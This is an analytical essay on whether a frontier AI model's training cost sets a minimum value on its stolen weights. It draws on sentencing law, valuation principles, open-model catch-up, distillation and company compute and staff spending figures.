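The US federal rules for sentencing thieves could offer official support for the floor. Under the Guidelines Manual (2025) of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal courts, a larger loss adds more "levels" to a theft offence, and more levels generally mean a longer recommended sentence. Under the manual's commentary, a judge estimating the loss from a theft of proprietary information, such as trade secrets, may consider "the cost of developing that information" or the reduction in its value that resulted from the offence.

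That wording comes from the November 2025 edition. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026), in force since 1 November 2026, raised the dollar thresholds to account for inflation, and the top band now starts above $750 million instead of $550 million. None of the seven amendments is about estimating loss, and the sentence about development cost appears to stand.

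So a judge could accept a model's training cost as evidence of loss, but that would not show that the weights were worth that much to the thief. Under the manual, the judge uses the greater of actual loss (the reasonably foreseeable monetary harm that resulted from the offence) and intended loss (the monetary harm the defendant purposely sought to inflict). The judge uses the offender's gain instead only when there is a loss that cannot reasonably be determined. Development cost therefore stands in for the harm to the victim, which is a different amount from V.

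The Commission also did not write development cost as a minimum, although it sets minimums elsewhere in the same commentary. For stolen payment cards, the loss is "not less than $500" per card, even if the thief charged less. Development cost is one of several factors for the judge to use where "appropriate and practicable".

The Commission can be this loose because it treats loss as a measure of how serious the offence was and how much blame the offender deserves. A judge needs only a reasonable estimate, and trade secrets have no open market price to start from, as the legal publisher JD Supra points out. Precision would also make little difference. Under the new thresholds, a loss between $35 million and $90 million adds 22 levels, and one between $90 million and $200 million adds 24. Estimates for GPT-4 range from $40 million for the final run to about $190 million for the whole development,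 a nearly fivefold difference that would change the result by two levels. In *United States v. Xue*, the trial court's decision in the GlaxoSmithKline case, the government submitted only that the loss was greater than $550 million, the start of the top band at the time.

Like the Third Circuit, at least one other court has been reluctant to rely on development cost alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in another trade secret case that the Commission adopted the current definition of intended loss in 2015. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* describes a case in which prosecutors equated intended loss with development cost. The court required them to prove that the defendant more likely than not meant the victims to lose that much. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Sentencing Disparities Can Lead to Increased Uncertainty for Victim Companies*,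 courts have also found that intended loss need not equal the gain the defendant hoped for.

There are decent reasons to base punishment on development cost where a court allows it. Stealing the product of years of work is serious whether or not the thief can profit from it, and a judge should not have to wait to see how the thief's business turns out. A court that took Grok 4's estimated $490 million training cost as the loss would add 28 offense levels whether the thief never got the copied weights running or built a company on them.

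## The case that training cost is not a floor

A buyer won't pay £400,000 for a house when an equally good one next door is on sale for £300,000, however much the first one cost to build. Valuers call this the principle of substitution, and their cost approach is based on it. The International Valuation Standards Council makes an exception where "undue time, inconvenience, risk or other factors are involved".

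Under this principle, cost sets a maximum on the value of stolen weights, not a minimum. If a thief could get an equally capable model for $300 million, the stolen copy is worth at most $300 million to that thief, and it may be worth much less. As with the rival that cancels its own run, the relevant cost is what the thief would pay today by the cheapest route, not what the developer spent.

### Money already spent

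Suppose two developers produce identical weights, but one spends $300 million on its training run and the other, which has better engineers, spends $30 million. A thief can do the same things with either copy, so both must be worth the same amount. The value of the weights therefore cannot come from what the developer spent.

Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and advise ignoring it when deciding what to do next. Valuers take a similar approach even with half-finished assets. The IVSC tells them to consider both the costs so far and whether those costs contributed to value. If a developer spends $100 million on a training run that fails, the resulting weights are worth almost nothing.

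Prices are often close to costs because most goods need continual production. When the price of bread falls below the cost of baking it, bakers bake less, and scarcity pushes the price back up. Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, so no such mechanism keeps its value from falling below the cost of training the model.

The sunk-cost argument shows that spending does not create value, but spending can still be evidence of value. People use it this way when they point out that the developer expected to earn its money back. A thief can infer from the training cost roughly what the developer once hoped to earn, but that estimate doesn't account for what competitors have released since.

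### The smaller of two amounts

The most that weights can be worth to a particular thief depends on two amounts. U is their value in use, meaning what the thief expects to gain from using the model after the costs of running it. A is the cost of the cheapest other route to the same ability. (In the earlier calculation for a rival developer, A stood for the extra cost of relying on a stolen copy. From here on, it means the cost of the alternative.)

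A thief with the weights gains U. Without them, the thief can either pay A for the same ability and keep U − A, or do nothing and gain nothing, and will choose whichever is better. The theft is worth the difference between having the weights and not having them:

V = U − max(U − A, 0) = min(U, A)

If U is larger than A, the theft saves the thief the price of the alternative, which is A. If U is smaller, the thief would never have paid for the alternative, and gains only U. A stolen copy is usually less convenient than an honest one, since the thief has to hide where it came from and gets no updates, so the result is really a maximum:

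V ≤ min(U, A)

V should not include everything the thief earns with the model. If it did, stealing a model that anyone can download would count as a gain of whatever the thief earned with it, even though the thief could have earned the same amount without stealing it. Accounting theorists use a rule of the same form to work out what an asset is worth to its owner. They take the lower of what it would cost to replace and what the owner could recover by using or selling it.

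Training cost is a floor on what stolen weights are worth to a thief only if the thief could earn at least that much with the model and its cheapest alternative would cost at least that much. Suppose training cost $300 million. An extortion gang that could make $5 million with the model gains at most $5 million from stealing it, however expensive the alternatives are. A large company that could earn $1 billion with the model, but could train an equivalent for $60 million, gains at most $60 million. Reselling the weights doesn't remove the limit, because a buyer won't pay more than it could earn with the model or more than its own cheapest alternative would cost.

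Each of the two main arguments for a floor addresses only half of this condition. The developer's expected earnings are evidence about U, and the training run that a rival could cancel is evidence about A. Both vary from thief to thief, U enormously, but several developments have been lowering A for almost everyone.

### Paying for access, or downloading something else

Someone who wants to use a model can often pay for access. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a blog post about the economics of AI companies, reports that closed models cost an average of $0.52 per million tokens in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. A group that needed ten billion tokens would pay about $5,200, or about $100,000 if its model cost twenty times the average. Stealing the weights would therefore save the group very little, even if they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to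 train.

For some thieves, paid access to a model is a poor substitute for its weights. Developers monitor what customers do, refuse some requests and ban accounts, so a thief who wants to strip out a model's safeguards or resell access needs the weights. But that thief could use an "open-weight" model, whose weights anyone can download, instead of stealing one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, as measured by Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

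In the same data, Grok 4, which xAI trained for $490 million and released in July 2025, scores 147.4 on the index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in late January 2026, scores 148.2. The error ranges overlap almost completely, so it is best to treat the two as equal. A thief who copied Grok 4 on the day of its release would have had less than seven months before A fell to roughly zero, at least for the abilities that the index measures.

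Moonshot also seems to have reached that level cheaply. Epoch's estimates imply that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. At Grok 4's price per operation, Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $6 million to train, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3. Even if Moonshot paid four times as much per operation, the cost would have been about $23 million.

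Test scores can overstate what a model can do in practice, which is what matters to a thief. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful assessment of practical ability because it is scathing about earlier open models. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that caused excitement in January 2025. Yet it finds the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

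Criminals can also download models that help with attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### Learning from the leader

A company that prefers to train its own model can also expect to pay less than the leader did, because the leader has already found out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes several ways this knowledge spreads. Researchers publish papers and pass on rumours. Competitors study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or train their own models on its output. Sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible, because a team can then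 concentrate on achieving it.

Denain and Wu looked in company accounts for signs that followers can skip many of the leader's experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. The Chinese developer MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of about 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%. Z.ai, also Chinese, doesn't clearly fit, at about 12%.

Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video-generation model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. When they leave out the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls close to OpenAI's, though this understates the share because the calculation still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. They conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question, which seems right.

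The share is an indirect measure of A, because a follower that saves money on one set of experiments may spend it on another, leaving its share unchanged. Total spending is more informative. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing in the year to September 2025, less than a third of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run alone. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

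Companies on these budgets are behind the leaders, but not far behind. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched the index score that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the previous August. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If A were anywhere near what the leaders spend, companies with less than a tenth of the money could hardly stay this close.

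### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation is training a weaker model on a leading model's answers to many questions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some distill other companies' models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax and over 3.4 million by Moonshot. Anthropic writes that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

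Anthropic doesn't put a number on that fraction, and it has an interest in making the practice sound effective, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If each of the 16 million exchanges it reports cost a dollar, which is only an assumption, the total would be $16 million. The developers would also have had to pay for training on the answers, and they would have needed a decent model of their own to start from.

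DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's language model BERT, is a measured example of the saving, though a small and old one. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computing to train, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This is about a thirtyfold saving for someone who already has access to BERT.

An honest buyer might have to leave unauthorised distillation out of the calculation because it breaks the developer's terms of service. Those terms are unlikely to deter someone prepared to steal weights, so A is sometimes lower for a thief than for a law-abiding company with the same staff and chips.

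### From $43,000 to $73

Even without copying anyone's answers, a developer can now train a model of a given ability for much less than it used to cost. The clearest example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, worked out what it would have cost at the rental prices of the time:

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 per chip-hour ≈ $43,000

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. The training took about three hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $73. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. Karpathy credits better chips, software, training algorithms and data, and he took most of his improvements from a public project where others had already tested them.

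His $73, like a published training cost, covers only the final run, so it is fair to compare it with the $43,000. Neither figure includes the cost of working out how to train the model. For a thief, even $73 is too high a value for A, because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights years ago.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and costs may be falling faster for larger models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This counts only better algorithms and data, so cheaper chips would come on top. For a training run that cost $490 million, the cost of reaching the same ability a year later would be:

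$490 million ÷ 10 = $49 million

At the ends of the author's range, it would be $245 million or about $10 million.

The author admits that the evidence is poor. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because researchers know the training compute of so few models, and partly because tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training. Lower figures are common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on an online forum, collects three that work out to about threefold to fourfold a year.

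At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research nonprofit in California, tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computing so far. This method comes closest to measuring A, since a thief would want the cheapest route. But each trend then depends on a handful of unusually efficient models, so the 60-fold estimate is unreliable.

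The case against a floor doesn't depend on which of these estimates is right. At any rate above onefold a year, the computing cost of matching a model falls below C at some point after its release, and the estimates differ only on how soon. After four months, matching a run that cost $490 million would cost about $390 million at twofold a year and about $230 million at tenfold.

### The newest model

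Defenders of the floor can fairly reply that these cheaper routes usually produce a model only as capable as last year's best. A thief who wants today's best model can't download an equal to it, and may be unable to train one at any price for several months. During that time A is very high, so the value of the weights depends almost entirely on U. A thief who cannot buy chips may never be able to train an equivalent.

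The four-month average may also make open models look closer than they are. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects that a single number for the gap hides which abilities it covers. Epoch's own results support this objection. Open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind in a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on assembling IKEA furniture. The leading models also keep advancing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year.

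So the rule needs a version for substitutes that are almost as good. Let U′ be what the thief could gain from the best available substitute, and A′ be what the substitute costs. As long as the substitute is worth having, the most the stolen weights can be worth is:

V ≤ A′ + (U − U′)

This quantifies the valuers' exception for time and inconvenience. If the substitute is a free download, A′ is zero, and the stolen weights are worth only the extra gain from having a better model until free models match it.

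That extra gain can be large, because customers pay a lot for the best models. Nicolas reports that a million tokens from open models cost $0.084 in October 2026, and that closed models cost about six times as much, up from about four times in January. Closed models accounted for 30% of the paid tokens on OpenRouter but 72% of the spending.

Nicolas argues that this premium goes to whichever model is newest, and that Anthropic and OpenAI keep it by releasing new models about every eight weeks, roughly twice as fast as open models catch up. A thief can't keep it this way, because the stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, and its original owner may be selling something better within a couple of months.

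Those prices also give a rough idea of how much a thief would have to sell. The difference between closed and open models is about $0.44 per million tokens. To earn an extra $490 million from that difference, a thief would have to sell:

$490 million ÷ $0.436 per million tokens ≈ 1,100 trillion tokens

Over four months, that is more than nine trillion tokens a day, before counting the cost of running the model. The newest models command a bigger premium than the average closed model, but even at ten times the average premium, the thief would need to sell more than 900 billion tokens a day. The thief would also need customers willing to pay full price to a seller who can't explain where the model came from.

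A very large company could perhaps use that many tokens in its own business. A government might gain as much without selling any, for example by using the model in research or intelligence work. Either would have to get most of that benefit within months of the theft, before it could download an equally good model.

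## Experiments and failed runs

Before a developer's final training run, its researchers test ideas on small models, check which ones still help at larger scale, generate synthetic training data, and sometimes train whole models that never go on sale. R&D compute is the computing used for all of this plus the final run. The published training cost, C, covers only the final run, so a thief who would otherwise have had to do the earlier work too saves more than C.

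### OpenAI's computing in 2024

The best-known breakdown for a leading developer is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* that OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The $1 billion was only one year's share, because OpenAI spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed that this meant two years, so the actual research spending was $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the two:

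$3 billion + $2 billion = $5 billion of R&D compute

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to the end of March 2025. The main ones were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. Together, the final runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, and the rest went to other research and training.

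The $5 billion is a rough figure. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. It also assumes that OpenAI spreads research costs over two years. If OpenAI spreads them over three, R&D compute was $6 billion and the final runs made up 8% of it. If research spending was only $1 billion, the share was 12%. But final runs would have to cost about five times Epoch's estimate to reach half of the total, so the main finding seems to hold for that year.

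The 10% share dates from when OpenAI was much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What GPT-4.5 cost

Most of the $480 million went to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from sale. Epoch had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about the amount of computation they performed, so it used the rental method and estimated chip-hours from the size of the cluster and the length of the run.

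For each input, Epoch AI gave a low value and a high value, with a 10% chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 10% chance that it lies above the high one. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days and the rent at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Using all the low values, and then all the high ones, gives:

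40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.19 billion

The high figure is nine times the low one, but each combines three unlikely values. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or below their low values is one in a thousand. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of about $390 million. If each input also follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in ratios rather than in amounts), there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

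OpenAI's 10% share depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of what GPT-4.5 cost to train. Final runs would be about 6% of R&D compute if it cost $205 million and about 17% if it cost $750 million.

C can be a poor measure of the cost of development. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total because experiments had grown. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 was about $9 billion. Ranking the two models' weights by C would put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, the model it replaced.

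### MiniMax and Z.ai

The pattern came from one company in one year, which is weak evidence about an industry. Denain and Wu could check it against two more companies when MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, because both had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. The figures cover the year to September 2025 for MiniMax and the year to June 2025 for Z.ai.

Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final runs for each company's published models. They counted models released in the twelve months starting one quarter after the spending period, since a developer pays for a model's research some months before releasing it. They priced each run by the rental method, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assumed that chips reached 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time generating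 answers. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The table sets their results beside Epoch's for OpenAI. The last two columns follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
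| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

The error bars are wide. For MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, the median share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. In each simulation, Denain and Wu used a single rental price for all of a company's models, so an error in that price shifts every model's estimated cost in the same direction and doesn't cancel out. The $216 million for Z.ai leaves out some equipment that the company owns and leases, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

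These are shares of spending, which is the relevant measure for estimating what a thief saves. The final runs' share of the computation is probably larger, because chips sit idle more during research, while people fix bugs or wait for the next job, than during a final run.

All three ratios are well above the median multiplier of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for the full development of individual models, and above the 2.7 that BLOOM's energy figures imply. Part of the gap exists because a company's yearly R&D compute includes work on later models and on ideas it abandons, so dividing it by the cost of that year's final runs overstates what any one model needed. A multiplier of 2.2 may be too low for a recent model, but 10 is probably too high.

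### Anthropic's prospectus

Denain and Wu hoped that more share listings would bring better data, and Anthropic's listing came in October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, for which Sacra gives a figure of $9.863 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined.

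These numbers are provisional. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts in the amended version are unaudited.

Downing (2026) reports an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.945 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on R&D. Less than a third, or under $3 billion, went on serving customers. If the rest was all R&D, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than OpenAI did in all of 2024.

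Anthropic's total R&D expense is a poor substitute. It was $9.74 billion for the half-year, according to R&D World, which is more than the entire computing bill, so it must include other costs such as salaries.

These totals don't give the number of training runs, the chips each one used, or how the R&D portion divides between experiments and final runs. Borrowing the other companies' shares gives a very wide range:

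9.6% × $6 billion ≈ $580 million

22.6% × $6 billion ≈ $1.36 billion

Either sum would have to cover the final runs of all the models Anthropic trained in that half-year, which could have included a billion-dollar run or only several smaller ones. We can't work out the price of a single run even from spending labeled "training". Epoch AI cites a report in *The Information* that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, but that figure covers all the company's training for the year.

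Timing makes the shares even harder to reuse. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. Each quarter's bill is therefore about 41% larger than the last, so matching a model to the wrong quarter's research will give a badly wrong ratio.

The third quarter also shows that cost is only a loose measure of how much computing a developer gets. About half of that quarter's computing, $5.0 billion, came under short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic "significantly more" than long-term ones for comparable computing. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

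### Interrupted, abandoned and unreleased

People use "failed run" for three things that affect C differently: an hour-long crash, a months-long run that a developer abandons, and a finished model that nobody gets to use.

Crashes are routine. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta logged 466 interruptions over 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training programs save their progress regularly, so a crash destroys only the work since the last save. Meta reported that the run still made useful progress more than 90% of the time. At $2 per chip-hour, the most it could have lost over those 54 days is:

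16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours × 10% × $2 ≈ $4.2 million

That is small compared with the model's $170 million cost at rental prices. C often already includes the loss from interruptions. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run counts the hours when the chips stood idle. An estimate based on the number of arithmetic operations counts those hours only if its utilisation figure allows for downtime. Adding a separate sum for interruptions would often count the same hours twice.

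Abandoned runs cost far more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for the model it hoped would be GPT-5. Each took months and fell short of what the researchers wanted. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars.

OpenAI got a product out of these runs, so not all of their cost is a hidden cost of GPT-5. It released the resulting model, which its staff called Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At least one of the disappointing attempts at GPT-5 was therefore probably the final run of GPT-4.5, and Epoch's estimate counts it as such. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, it would have spent the same amount on computing, but that run would have counted as an experiment, and the share spent on final runs would have dropped from 9.6% to about 2%.

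Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights, in April 2025, while it was still in training. In July *The New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. If stolen weights were always worth at least their training cost, a thief would have gained at least as much from copying Behemoth as Meta spent on the run. That is hard to believe, because Meta had its own data centres and billions of users and still did not consider the model good enough to release.

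Meta got some use out of Behemoth by training a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick, partly on Behemoth's outputs. Anyone can download Maverick, so some of the money spent on Behemoth paid for abilities that a thief could get for free.

A developer may also hold back an excellent model because it would be dangerous if misused or too expensive to serve. Its weights might be worth a great deal to a thief, but there would probably be no published training cost to compare that value with.

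### Charging shared research to one model

Most experiments help more than one model. If researchers find a better way to filter text, every model they train afterwards benefits, so there is no single model to which the experiment's whole cost belongs. Oil refineries have the same problem, because one barrel of crude yields petrol, diesel and other products. A refinery can divide the cost of the barrel by volume or by selling price, but it has no way to measure what the petrol alone cost.

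OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how much the choice of rule matters. Outside the final runs, its R&D compute came to:

$5 billion − $0.48 billion = $4.52 billion

One reasonable rule is to charge this to models in proportion to the cost of their final runs, on the theory that bigger projects need more preparation. GPT-4.5's final run, at $390 million, was 81% of the total for final runs:

$0.39 billion + 0.81 × $4.52 billion ≈ $4.1 billion

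Another is to divide it equally among the four main models that Epoch names, since each was a separate product with its own problems to solve:

$0.39 billion + $4.52 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $1.5 billion

Epoch estimates that GPT-4o's final training run took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. At the geometric midpoint of that range, the run would have cost about $31 million, assuming H100s that ran at 40% of their rated speed and cost $2 an hour each.

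| Model | Final run alone | With research shared by final-run cost | With research shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $4.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| GPT-4o | $31 million | $320 million | $1.2 billion |

Dividing research costs in proportion to each model's final-run cost, rather than equally, makes GPT-4.5 nearly three times as expensive and GPT-4o less than a third as expensive. Both methods also assign the 2024 models the cost of research that OpenAI was doing for GPT-5 and its successors.

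Accountants could defend either rule for dividing the cost, so GPT-4.5's full development cost, D, could be $1.5 billion or $4.1 billion. A thief with a copy of the weights gains the same amount under either rule. This is a serious problem for the argument that weights are worth at least D, and that C is therefore a cautious minimum.

A more sensible measure of GPT-4.5's cost is what OpenAI would have saved by not making it, which is the cost of the final run plus only those experiments that no other model needed. The median multiplier of 2.2 gives about $860 million, but this is a guess because the multiplier is based on a handful of older models.

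### What a thief would have repeated

The same kind of question works for the thief. The value of stolen weights can't exceed A, the cost of the thief's cheapest other route to the same ability, so experiments matter only if that route includes them:

A = cost of the final run + cost of the experiments the thief would have had to repeat

A rival about to build an equivalent of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI's prices would have had to spend about $390 million on the final run. If it did not know how to build the model, it would also have had to spend about $470 million on experiments, based on the 2.2 multiplier, so C is less than half of the cost it would avoid by stealing the weights. If it had just hired engineers who knew the whole recipe, it would have needed only the $390 million.

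Real competitors are somewhere in between, and probably closer to the uninformed rival than the case against a floor implies. MiniMax and Z.ai can read the leaders' papers and study their models, but they still spend several times as much on experiments as on final runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that learning from others doesn't eliminate the cost of experimenting. Even after competitors knew that reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked, they needed time to figure out how to build their own.

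This means that some of the low figures for A need correcting. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 on Epoch's index within seven months, would have cost something like $6 million to $23 million to train, but that covers only its final run. Nobody has published Moonshot's ratio of R&D compute to final runs, so the best available guides are MiniMax's 4.4 and Z.ai's 8.1:

$6 million × 4.4 ≈ $26 million

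$23 million × 8.1 ≈ $186 million

So a company that wanted to catch up with Grok 4 might have had to spend up to eight times the cost of its final run. Even the higher figure for Kimi K2.5, which includes a share of its developer's other work, is well under half of the $490 million that Grok 4's final run cost.

Stealing a model also wouldn't let a competitor cancel all of its experiments. MiniMax's research is partly for its next model, and it would have to continue that research even if it stole another company's current one. The stolen weights don't record the training data, the settings the developer tried, or the runs that failed. A thief who also copied the developer's experiment logs could avoid repeating some of that work, but those logs would be nearly as useful without the weights to a company about to train its own model.

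## Staff, data and post-training

Besides computing, a developer pays the staff who design and run the training, buys some of its data, and spends heavily on post-training, which published cost figures often leave out. As with experiments, these costs add to a thief's gain only if the thief would otherwise have had to pay them.

### Pay for GPT-4's 284 contributors

The 29% to 49% staff share that Cottier and colleagues found is still the most detailed public estimate for particular models. Without company shares, the range falls to 19% to 33%. (One passage of the paper gives 21% as the lower end.)

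Companies don't publish their payroll by project, so the researchers started from the people each model's technical report credits:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

OpenAI credited 284 people for GPT-4. The researchers assumed that each gave the project between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%, and that median pay was $330,000 a year, including shares, taxes and benefits. Multiplying the medians gives:

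284 × 0.20 × $330,000 ≈ $18.7 million for each year of development

Working time is the weakest input, because the top of its range is sixteen times the bottom and nobody outside the company can check it. Google credited 941 people for Gemini Ultra, and although the researchers assumed that 428 of them gave only about 1% of their time, they still suspect that their estimate is too high. Gemini Ultra's staff share reached 49% partly because Google's own chips made its hardware cheap.

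Shares make such a difference because their value varies so much more than salaries do. The researchers put base salaries between $140,000 and $160,000, but yearly share awards anywhere from $35,000 to $490,000. At the geometric midpoints, salary with taxes and benefits comes to about $198,000 and shares to about $131,000, so shares are 40% of pay. If staff make up 29% of a model's cost, removing the shares leaves:

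(0.29 × 0.6) ÷ (0.29 × 0.6 + 0.71) ≈ 20%

That is close to the 19% in the paper.

### Anthropic's payroll in 2026

Pay has risen a lot since then. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Its employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year (Kabir, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). This average covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and it is almost four times the median that Cottier and colleagues used for research staff.

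*Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that share awards made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values an award at the shares' value on the day it grants them, then spreads the expense over the years the employee must stay to earn them. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. A new employee who received the same number of shares in May as a colleague had the previous September would therefore have added up to five times as much to the recorded staff cost for the same work.

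Whether to count this pay depends on the purpose. It uses no cash, but existing shareholders bear it because their stake shrinks. Anthropic leaves it out of its adjusted profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and an adjusted profit margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion. The adjustment also removes about $2 billion that Anthropic recorded for matching its employees' charitable donations. Counting the matching donations as pay would more than double the quarter's staff bill.

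The table sets Anthropic's staff costs, including shares, beside its spending on computing and infrastructure. The last column follows by arithmetic.

| Period in 2026 | Staff | Computing and infrastructure | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion | 26% |
| July to September | $1.7 billion | $9.86 billion | 15% |

If only cash pay is counted, the share for the third quarter drops to about 6%. None of these figures is a share of development cost, because the computing bill includes serving customers and the payroll includes people who never work on models. Downing's estimate implied that about $6 billion of the first-half computing bill went on R&D. Staff would have made up 34% of total R&D spending if the whole payroll had also gone on R&D, and 21% if half of it had. That suggests the upper part of the 29% to 49% range is too high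 for Anthropic today. The comparison is rough because Anthropic rents much of its computing at prices that include a supplier's profit, while Cottier's team counted only depreciation and electricity.

MiniMax's figures allow a cruder check. The company had 385 employees at the end of September 2025, according to its prospectus, and spent $141 million on R&D compute in the preceding year. Staff would have had to cost about $58 million, or $150,000 each, to make up 29% of combined spending on staff and compute. That is possible, but it is a high average for a whole company in Shanghai.

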